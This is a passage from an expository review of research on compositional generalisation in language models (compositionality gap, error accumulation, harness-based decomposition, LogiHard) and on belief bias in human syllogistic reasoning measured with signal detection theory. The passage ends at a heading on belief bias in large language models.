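Kong and colleagues also tested what a model should practise during reinforcement learning. Their tasks apply functions to strings of letters. Each task combines skills, which are the functions themselves, with routing mechanisms, which determine which earlier results go into which later step. There are 24 skills and ten routing mechanisms. In f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), for instance, the model must apply functions 11 and 3 to the same string and then pass both results to function 7.

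The model first learned to imitate correct worked solutions to three-step problems. It then went through 300 rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the reward depended only on the final string. The table shows its accuracy on new four-step combinations.

| Reinforcement learning on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Three-step combinations | 42.6% |

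Practising the parts alone helped a little, but practising combinations helped nearly four times as much and also taught the parts. In a related experiment, models trained only on three-step problems scored 43.7 points higher on single functions after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. On new combinations of two to eight steps, the average advantage was 40.3 points. The gain therefore extended well beyond the length of the training problems. In the experiment in the table, however, the model still got more than half of the four-step problems wrong.

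Kong and colleagues tested whether parts can be learned separately and combined later by removing eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell on problems that used those functions. Adding them back as single-step exercises helped little with deeper combinations, but including them in combinations restored much of the lost accuracy. Removing a routing mechanism had a similar effect, and simpler combinations restored the mechanism better than deeper ones did.

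Their explanation is that a model must learn how parts connect as well as what each part does. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a model can solve a new combination if each local connection in it has occurred in training. Context-tying may be a case where such a connection is missing.

The two training stages also need different data. Reinforcement learning produced the best results on new combinations when its problems did not overlap with those used for imitation, and the worst when imitation had already covered all of them. The imitation stage still needed to include every function. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of it, accuracy after reinforcement learning barely fell on familiar three-step combinations, from 98% to 96%, but dropped from 55% to 36% on new ones. A test of only familiar combinations would have shown almost none of this loss.

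Kong and colleagues looked for the same effect in two publicly available models, Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained further to reason at length. They had both models solve 643 mathematics problems and labelled each step by type. The reasoning version used a greater variety of two-step and three-step sequences. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes steps easier to recombine, but it is much weaker evidence than the string experiments because nobody controlled which combinations the two models had already seen.

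## Composing several steps: direct answers, written steps and programs

Some compositional tasks chain operations, so the result of one step is the input to the next. For example, a model can work out when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born by going from the book to John Boyne, and from Boyne to 1971. Boyne's name appears in neither the question nor the answer. The model can write the name down on the way, represent it internally without writing it, or skip it by using a learned direct link between the book and the year.

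### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022 for the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets each step right on its own. If a model gets both steps right for 80 questions but answers only 50 of the 80 two-step questions correctly, the gap is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Press and colleagues found the gap in GPT-3. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it in newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each. One task is to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, and another is to add 100 to a number and double the result. The prompt contained ten solved examples that gave only inputs and final answers.

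| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 18% |

Larger models have smaller gaps, but with diminishing returns. The gap did not shrink between the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and the instruction-trained one with 405 billion. The reasoning models did better than ordinary models of the same generation. Why o4-mini improved so much is unclear, because OpenAI has not published how the model works and it can also use external tools.

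The gap can overstate the difficulty of composition, because a model that recalls a fact unreliably may give it when asked directly but fail to recall it within a longer question. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore first checks that a model gives the same answer to several paraphrases of each single question. Among six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights, two training recipes differed by less than 2 percentage points in factual stability but by over 40 points in the composition failures that remained after this check, a difference too large for unreliable recall to explain.

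The gap can also understate the difficulty, because a correct answer may come from a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" can answer correctly without identifying the year. They therefore exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

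Training models on invented facts guards against shortcuts more thoroughly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, then asking two-step questions. When the models had to answer directly, they failed to combine two invented facts, though they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. They combined invented facts accurately when they could write out the steps.

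*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports that a model trained on synthetic biographies answered 97% of single-step questions correctly but almost none of the two-step ones. The researchers tried nine ways of adding composed facts to the training data. These helped with new questions about people in the added data, but never with questions about anyone else. This resembles context-tying, since the model could recall the facts about the other people and had been trained to combine facts, but did not combine theirs.

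Models can reach direct answers in different ways internally. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal state of a small Llama 3 model after each layer to see which words it was closest to producing. In the antonym task, the English antonym appeared before its Spanish translation. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name left no detectable trace. Such traces were only weakly related to accuracy across tasks, so a model can answer well without an obvious intermediate step. Conversely, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate item but then fail to use it in later layers.

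### Multiplication and "Faith and Fate"

Longer chains make it easier to see what a model has learned in place of a procedure. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, studied multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem from dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by building up from smaller ones. They represented each problem as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and the arrows show which values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the steps are as follows:

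1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63. Write 3 and carry 6.
2. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28.
3. Add the carried 6 to get 34.
4. Put 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

The graph measures a problem's difficulty independently of a model's performance. A problem is deeper if its longest chain of dependent steps is longer, and wider if more values need to be computed in parallel.

Accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4% of products of two four-digit numbers. Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on large numbers of multiplication problems. It did well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones, whether or not it was trained to write out the working.

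They attribute this to subgraph matching, in which a model recognises pieces of the computation from its training data and joins them. To test this, they checked whether the steps leading to each value in a test problem also occurred in the training data. The steps occurred there much more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. The models also tended to get the first and last digits of a product right even when the rest was wrong. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn it as a separate pattern.

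This evidence is suggestive but correlational. Pieces that are common in training also tend to be short and simple, and a model with a real but unreliable procedure would also do better on those. The failure on larger problems is stronger evidence against a general procedure, at least in models from 2023.

### How errors accumulate

*Faith and Fate* also offers a mathematical argument that long chains are bound to fail. In its simplest form, suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of getting two steps right is p × p, and for n steps it is pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 steps with probability

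0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to draw a more optimistic conclusion. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.99 this is about 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 it is about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

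Both conclusions depend on a constant error rate, which GPT-4's multiplication scores don't support. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If errors occurred only in these products, GPT-4's score of 59% on the three-digit problems would imply about 94.3% accuracy per product. This simple form of error accumulation predicts a score of about 39% (0.943¹⁶) on the four-digit problems, but GPT-4 scored 4%.

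Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption directly with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this experiment, got fewer than half of its runs entirely right by turn 15.

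Part of the reason is that the steps are not independent. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, accuracy on turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models showed this effect too, although they were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right. But accuracy stayed stable in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

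The argument also fails if a model can notice and repair its errors. Suppose a correct chain goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability c. In the long run the two flows balance, and the share of chains in a correct state settles at

c / (c + ε)

With ε = 0.01 and no repair, this share eventually falls to zero. If the model repairs a wrong state 20% of the time, the share settles at about 95%, however long the chain. The *Faith and Fate* result for long chains holds only if repair is unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for a model that writes its answer once without checking, but less so for a reasoning model that rechecks its work.

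A system built around a model can also correct the model's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. Earlier work had found that reasoning models could solve it with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

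Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate model call, which received only what it needed for that move. They repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four votes gives about 99%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models that do not reason at length. However, voting only works if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. It removes random slips but not errors caused by a surface heuristic, because the model will usually give the same wrong answer again.

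### Direct answers, written steps and code

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces. A model that answers directly therefore has to complete the whole chain with very little computation, whereas one that writes down an intermediate result can use it in the next step. Sinha and colleagues measured the difference by giving models many words at once, asking for their sum, and recording the longest list each model could add with at least 80% accuracy.

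No model that answered directly got past six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached over 100. Among the other 2025 reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

Written steps also make a result easier to interpret. A model that gives only final answers may succeed on a new sequence of operations because that sequence happens to compute the same function as a familiar one. If the model writes correct intermediate results, this explanation is less likely.

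Code almost entirely removes the problem of execution for tasks like this one. A short program can look up 2,000 numbers and add them without error, so the model only has to write the program correctly. Many tasks also contain steps that are hard to program, such as deciding what a question is about, but the program can call a language model for each of those steps.

### Programs that call models

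A harness is the software around a language model that determines what text each call receives and what happens to the output. In an ordinary harness, the model receives the whole history of its work, which becomes longer and less like its training data as a task goes on. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends the pieces to fresh model calls and combines the replies.

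If a task requires sorting thousands of short texts into categories and counting them, each call to the model might label a small batch while the code adds up the labels. An input eight times longer needs more calls, but each call looks the same as before. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution", meaning that each call is familiar even though the task as a whole is new. They count a call as familiar if the model can handle it reliably, whether or not it occurred in training. This makes the idea somewhat circular as an explanation of success, although they checked on one benchmark that the calls were about as accurate in long tasks as in short ones.

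The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the RLM harness, performance on the long versions closely followed performance on the short ones. The bare model often learned the short versions better but improved less on the long ones. This was a hard test for the bare model because some of the long inputs exceeded its normal limit, which the researchers had to extend artificially.

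Harnesses that could run code but not call further models also did well when a program could solve the whole task, but they struggled when the task needed many separate judgements.

Training on short tasks helped much less when the new tasks had to be divided up differently. On eight harder benchmarks, it raised the 30-billion-weight model's average with the RLM harness from 15.3 to 22.3, but the model without the harness had scored 22.6 before this training. For a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the harness alone raised the average from 30.5 to 46.1, and short-task training added only 2.4 points. Training on tasks tailored to the benchmarks brought the average to 58.5, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar problems because Claude Opus 5.5 had designed those tasks after seeing separate examples from the same benchmarks.

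An experiment by Zhang and colleagues can also be compared with the pⁿ formula. They chose 87 tasks that the tailored model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the steps were independent, the model would complete 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the chains. It completed 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. Selection may explain some of the shortfall, because tasks chosen for high scores tend to score lower when repeated. But after further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, the model completed 77.5%, so working through all four tasks in one growing history must have caused part of the problem. Hinting that the model should do this, without the further training, lowered the score to 47.2%.

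### Whether the model or the system generalises

In the Towers of Hanoi system, Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves, much as a least-to-most prompt shows a model how to split a command. The model made each move reliably, and the program extended this to a million moves. In the RLM, by contrast, the model writes the program, so it has to generalise when choosing a suitable way to divide up an unfamiliar task. The programming language provides the ability to repeat a step any number of times.

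A loop that applies one operation to every item in a list is a rule over variables, part of the kind of symbolic system that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary. The success of a system that uses such a loop doesn't count against their claim about networks, and arguably supports it. Testing the whole system is enough to judge whether its answers are reliable, but judging what the network has learned also requires its score without the harness and knowledge of who decided how to split the task.

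### Judging options and combining them

Some of the most recent results for reasoning models come from LogiHard, a test whose steps are easy individually but hard to combine. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces the test, which converts multiple-choice questions from examinations such as the LSAT and the Chinese civil service exam. The four original options become statements I to IV, and the new options are combinations of them. If II was the original answer, then "II or IV" and "not IV" are both correct, and "only IV" is wrong. The model has to select every correct option and no others.

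The table shows accuracy on all original questions, on hard questions in the original format, and on hard questions in the combined format.

| Model | All originals | Hard, original format | Hard, combined format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 79.5% | 63.9% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.5% | 61.8% | 30.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 74.2% | 30.0% |
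| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 54.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| o3 | 81.0% | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.0% | 65.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 72.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.5% | 51.7% | 5.0% |

The drop between the last two columns ranges from 26 to 56 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives 31 to 56. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered 30 hard questions in both formats, and their accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 79.5%.

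Of the 408 failures Liu and colleagues examined, 89.9% involved a mistake in combining the original statements and 21.1% involved a mistake about the statements themselves (some involved both). In 58.3% of all responses to combined questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct options, even though it had recognised others in its reasoning. In one puzzle about traffic restrictions, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to select all the correct options. It worked out that "only I", "not III" and "not IV" were all true, but gave just "only I" as its answer. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to training on questions with a single right answer. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training.

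The comparison between people and models is less reliable than it appears because their percentages come from different sets of questions. The volunteers all answered the same 30 questions, while a program chose up to 60 questions per format for each model, based on that model's estimated ability.

Some of the answer keys are also questionable. One question asks which statement most effectively challenges the claim that smoking may not shorten life. The official answer is II, that the non-smoking groups also have a poor diet. LogiHard therefore treats the other statements as false, including III, that smoking is a major cause of fatal cancers. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that III also challenges the claim and rejected the option "not III and not IV". Under the answer key, this is an error of combination, but the model's reading seems at least as good. An option can be second best without being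 false, so the conversion is only safe for questions where exactly one statement follows. The volunteers' high scores suggest that people mostly understood the options as intended, but nobody has reported how many of the models' errors come from such items.

These results are also for models given only a plain prompt. Once a model has judged statements I to IV, a few lines of code could work out whether each option, such as "II or IV", is true. A harness that ran this code might remove much of the drop, though Liu and colleagues did not try one. The study also does not cover the models OpenAI and Anthropic have released since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

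## Belief bias in human reasoning and how it is measured

People handled LogiHard's combined answer options well, but they do much worse when the conclusion of a short argument conflicts with their beliefs. Psychologists have studied this effect for about a century. They still disagree about whether belief makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or only changes how readily they call an argument valid.

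### Crossing validity with believability

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) set the pattern for most later experiments. People often misread "All A are B" as also meaning that all B are A, so what looked like belief bias in some earlier studies might have come from misread premises. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using only premises with "no" and "some", which stay true when their terms are swapped.

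In their first experiment, 24 students each received four problems, one for every combination of validity and believability. Each problem presented two premises within a passage of about 80 words on a topic such as smoking or police dogs. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows the smoking problems without the surrounding text, and how often students accepted each type of conclusion across all topics.

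| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% |
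| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive | Some cigarettes are not addictive | 8% |

The conclusion of the invalid, believable argument does not follow from its premises, although it is tempting to accept because it is true. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and cheap cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false.

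Researchers read three effects from these percentages:

- Logic: the students accepted 69% of valid arguments and 50% of invalid ones, a difference of 19 points.
- Belief: they accepted 92% of believable conclusions and 27% of unbelievable ones, a difference of 65 points.
- The interaction between the two: validity made a difference of 38 points when the conclusion was unbelievable, and no difference at all when it was believable.

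Students accepted the invalid, believable conclusion twice as often as the valid, unbelievable one, even though the two arguments had the same premises. This largely answers the objection that students may have been reacting to odd premises, since a valid argument can only have a false conclusion if at least one of its premises is false.

Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, produced the same but less extreme pattern. Showing some students only the premises, without a passage around them, made no significant difference. In the last experiment, the instructions said twice that students should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically. They still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

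Some of the students also thought aloud as they worked. In about a quarter of these records, the student mentioned a premise before the conclusion, which suggests they were trying to reason from one to the other. These students wrongly rejected 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% for students who mentioned only the conclusion. They wrongly accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% for the conclusion-only group. Reasoning from the premises therefore seems to reduce belief bias without removing it, although Evans and colleagues warn that students may have said some of these things to justify their answers after the fact.

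### The Wason selection task

Content also affects how people test a rule. In the Wason selection task, an experimenter shows four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and states the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with D on one side and something other than 3 on the other can break the rule. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. Nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

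In a social version of the Wason selection task, each card stands for a person in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Far more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old than solve the abstract version. Success rates vary with the wording and the sample, but are typically around 10% for the abstract version and around 70% for the drinking version.

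Training in logic helps less than one might expect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version of the Wason selection task. Their own participants had to choose exactly two cards, which gave them a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly, and overall they did not score significantly above chance. Participants who took longer scored higher, mainly when the rule was realistic.

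In the abstract version of the selection task, participants check whether a rule is true, while in the drinking version they take the rule for granted and check who might be breaking it. Some of the improvement may come from this difference, so the selection task provides weaker evidence than the syllogisms do that content alone affects reasoning.

Content effects also depend on how hard the problem is. Lampinen and colleagues gave people premises such as "If puddles are bigger than seas" and had them choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". Accuracy was high, and the believability of the right answer did not significantly affect it. InferSent showed context-tying on the same kind of comparison. People therefore show a similar failure on harder problems than the one the network failed, though scores near the maximum leave little room for an effect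 to show.

### Rival explanations

Most theories of belief bias are attempts to explain the interaction, because it seems to show that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. The table lists the main ones, based partly on the review in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018).

| Explanation | How belief enters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
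| Selective scrutiny | People accept believable conclusions without checking them, and examine the logic only when a conclusion is unbelievable | Validity matters only for unbelievable conclusions |
| Misinterpreted necessity | People fall back on belief when the premises allow a conclusion but don't guarantee it | Belief matters for invalid arguments and hardly at all for valid ones |
| Mental models | People imagine a situation that fits the premises, and look for a counterexample only if the conclusion is unbelievable | People tell valid from invalid arguments better when conclusions are unbelievable |
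| Dual processes | A fast process answers from belief, while a slower one works out the logic | Time pressure increases the bias, and people take longer when logic and belief conflict |
| Response shift | People need less evidence to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable | People tell valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases |

Selective scrutiny fits the first experiment of 1983 perfectly, but not the other two. In those, when conclusions were believable, students accepted 86% and 91% of valid arguments but only 66% and 67% of invalid ones, so they must have checked the logic of some of them. Under selective scrutiny, students who started from the conclusion should also have turned to the premises much more often when they disbelieved it, but the share of spoken records showing this rose only from 27% for believable conclusions to 31% for unbelievable ones.

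Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, treat misinterpreted necessity as the main alternative. It explains why people accept the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which is compatible with the premises. By itself, it doesn't explain why over half of the students in the first experiment rejected a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion.

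The materials may also have contributed to the interaction. On a seven-point believability scale, other students rated the believable conclusions close to the top, but the unbelievable ones only about one point below the middle. Belief may therefore have increased acceptance of believable conclusions more than it increased rejection of unbelievable ones.

Evidence from time pressure supports the dual-process view. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) cites a 2005 study by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, which found that people rely more on their beliefs when they have to answer quickly. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) tested 157 people and found that they were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. The extra time suggests that people notice the conflict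 even when they answer from belief.

Belief bias also affects young children. When told that all cats bark and that Rex is a cat, they often deny that Rex barks, but they are more willing to accept it if the experimenter introduces the story as make-believe. The children can evidently make the inference, and the framing affects whether they do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that belief bias shows a lack of the inference rule.

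The simplest dual-process account, in which belief always comes before logic, now looks doubtful. *When fast logic meets slow belief* argues that information about validity is available early. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* draws a similar conclusion from how long people spend looking at problems, and proposes that the two processes run in parallel and that any conflict between them takes time to resolve.

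If logic is available early, we still need to explain why people answer from belief. *When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that belief bias might be an average over different strategies, some based on validity and others on belief. The 1983 data hint that people do not each stick to one strategy. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and their answer to one barely helped predict their answer to the other. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other.

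### Separating discrimination from willingness

Every explanation in the table except the response shift concerns the reasoning itself. To test the response shift against the others, we need separate measures of how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones and how willing they are to say "valid".

Signal detection theory provides a way to do this. It assumes that each argument seems more or less strong to the person judging it. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two sets of strengths overlap, and each follows a bell curve. The person says "valid" whenever an argument's apparent strength is above some threshold. Let H be the share of valid arguments that the person accepts, and F the share of invalid ones. If the two curves are equally wide, then:

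d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A value of 0 means the person can't tell valid from invalid arguments. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means the person is inclined to say "valid".

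Here is an invented example:

| Conclusion | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Unbelievable | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

For believable conclusions, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.70) about 0.52, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.76. This person reasons considerably better about unbelievable conclusions if we measure by the difference between H and F, but if we use d′, they discriminate almost equally well in both cases and belief has changed only how much evidence they require. The measures disagree because a given improvement in evidence changes the acceptance rate less when the rate is already near 0% or 100%.

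Comparing accuracy on congruent and incongruent items doesn't avoid the problem. In the example, accuracy is 80% when logic and belief agree and 45% when they conflict. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, showed that, with equal numbers of valid and invalid items, the gap between these two accuracies is always

½[(H + F for believable conclusions) − (H + F for unbelievable conclusions)]

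The gap therefore measures only how much more often people accept believable conclusions. Rotello and Heit illustrated this with data on abstract syllogisms, which have no believable or unbelievable content. One group of participants had been told that 85% of the arguments were valid, and another that 15% were, although half were valid in both cases. Rotello and Heit treated the first group's answers as if they concerned believable conclusions and the second group's as if they concerned unbelievable ones, and found accuracies of 74% on "congruent" items and 44% on "incongruent" ones.

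### Does belief affect discrimination?

The interaction in the 1983 experiments remains when it is measured with d′. The table shows d′ calculated from the acceptance rates in those experiments and in a 2010 experiment by Dube, Rotello and Heit.

| Experiment | Believable: H, F | Unbelievable: H, F | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, first | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.46, 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
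| 1983, second | 0.86, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.13 | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| 1983, third | 0.91, 0.67 | 0.53, 0.06 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 2010 | 0.86, 0.61 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

In all three older experiments, students seem to have distinguished valid from invalid arguments much better when the conclusions were unbelievable. The difference in the 2010 data is small.

These figures need some caution because they come from rates pooled over many people. In an example from Trippas and colleagues, two people both have a sensitivity of 1, but one is strict and accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments, while the other is lenient and accepts 84% and 50%. Their average rates are 57% and 28%, which give a sensitivity of only 0.76. If people differ more in strictness for one type of conclusion than for the other, pooling can create a difference in sensitivity that no individual shows, or hide a real one.

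Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, used a mathematical model to separate reasoning from response bias. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies, they found that the usual acceptance data were too sparse to choose between rival accounts of belief bias.

Dube and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each judgement. From these ratings, a researcher can work out H and F for a range of thresholds, from strict to lenient, and plot each pair as a point. Using H − F to measure discrimination assumes that these points lie on a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a curve. Dube and colleagues found a curve, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell along the same one. They concluded that belief bias is purely a shift in willingness to say "valid", and that decades of research had tried to explain an interaction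 produced by the wrong measure.

Critics replied that the line might still be straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. They added that a model in which belief affects reasoning fitted the data at least as well. Klauer and Kellen also pointed out in 2011 that a believable conclusion could produce the same results by making every argument seem stronger, valid or not, because moving both bell curves to the right changes acceptance rates in the same way as moving the threshold to the left.

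The best evidence on average discrimination comes from Trippas and colleagues, who combined 22 studies that collected confidence ratings from a total of 993 people. Their model allowed for differences between people, types of syllogism and studies. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the ranges of plausible values overlapped almost completely. A difference of practically zero was about seven times more probable after taking the data into account than before. They also found that the two bell curves were about equally wide, so the simple formula for d′, which doesn't require confidence ratings, is usually adequate. Earlier evidence that the widths differed seems to have come from pooling data.

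Belief can affect some people's reasoning even when the average difference is near zero. According to Rotello and Heit, an earlier study by Trippas and others found that belief affected accuracy among people of higher cognitive ability, on complex syllogisms and without a time limit. The mental-models account would predict roughly this if looking for a counterexample takes effort, since only people with enough ability and time would complete the search. The finding may also help explain the large differences in the 1983 experiments, where students could take as long as they liked, but nobody has shown this.

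Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tested whether belief changes people's threshold for accepting an argument or how strong the argument seems to them. They put a nonsense word in the premises, as in "No beers are krabbers", so that only the conclusion would be believable or unbelievable. In one experiment, 38 students judged arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions. In another, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones.

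Stephens and colleagues reasoned that if belief makes arguments seem stronger, a group that sees only believable conclusions should raise its threshold for calling an argument valid, and the bias should disappear. The bias was about as large between groups as within them, so they concluded that belief shifts the threshold. This inference assumes that people set their threshold according to the arguments they see. People with a fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should seem would show the bias between groups even if belief only made arguments seem stronger.

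### Is belief bias an error?

Using prior belief to judge an argument is often sensible, because everyday premises are uncertain and a valid argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true. If two premises are each 90% likely to be true, there is up to a 20% chance that at least one is false, so validity guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 80% likely. A person who thinks the conclusion is 5% likely therefore has good reason to doubt a premise. Someone who rejects a valid argument that some cigarettes are not addictive may be reasoning this way.

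Evans and colleagues told their students to assume that the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion followed. By that standard, answers based on belief were wrong. Repeating the instructions more strictly did not remove the bias, so the students had probably not just overlooked them. Separating validity from belief also matters in practice. Trippas and colleagues note that a court may need to assess the form of an argument, and that people's beliefs are often mistaken, so they need some way to reason without taking those beliefs for granted.

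Doubting the premises is no reason to accept an invalid argument. A better defence of people who do so might be that they are answering the question they usually face, which is whether to believe the conclusion. If so, they can reasonably accept that some addictive things are not cigarettes, however poor the argument for it.

Belief can even be evidence about validity. If most premises people encounter are true, a false conclusion is a good sign that the argument is invalid. Judging arguments by belief would then be a heuristic with high ecological validity, like InferSent's reliance on shared words in SNLI. The experiments would expose this heuristic by making half of the arguments with unbelievable conclusions valid.

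This defence works better for rejecting unbelievable conclusions than for accepting believable ones, because invalid arguments often have true conclusions. Yet in the three experiments of 1983, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions (66% to 92%) more often than they rejected valid arguments with unbelievable ones (38% to 54%).

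## Belief bias in large language models

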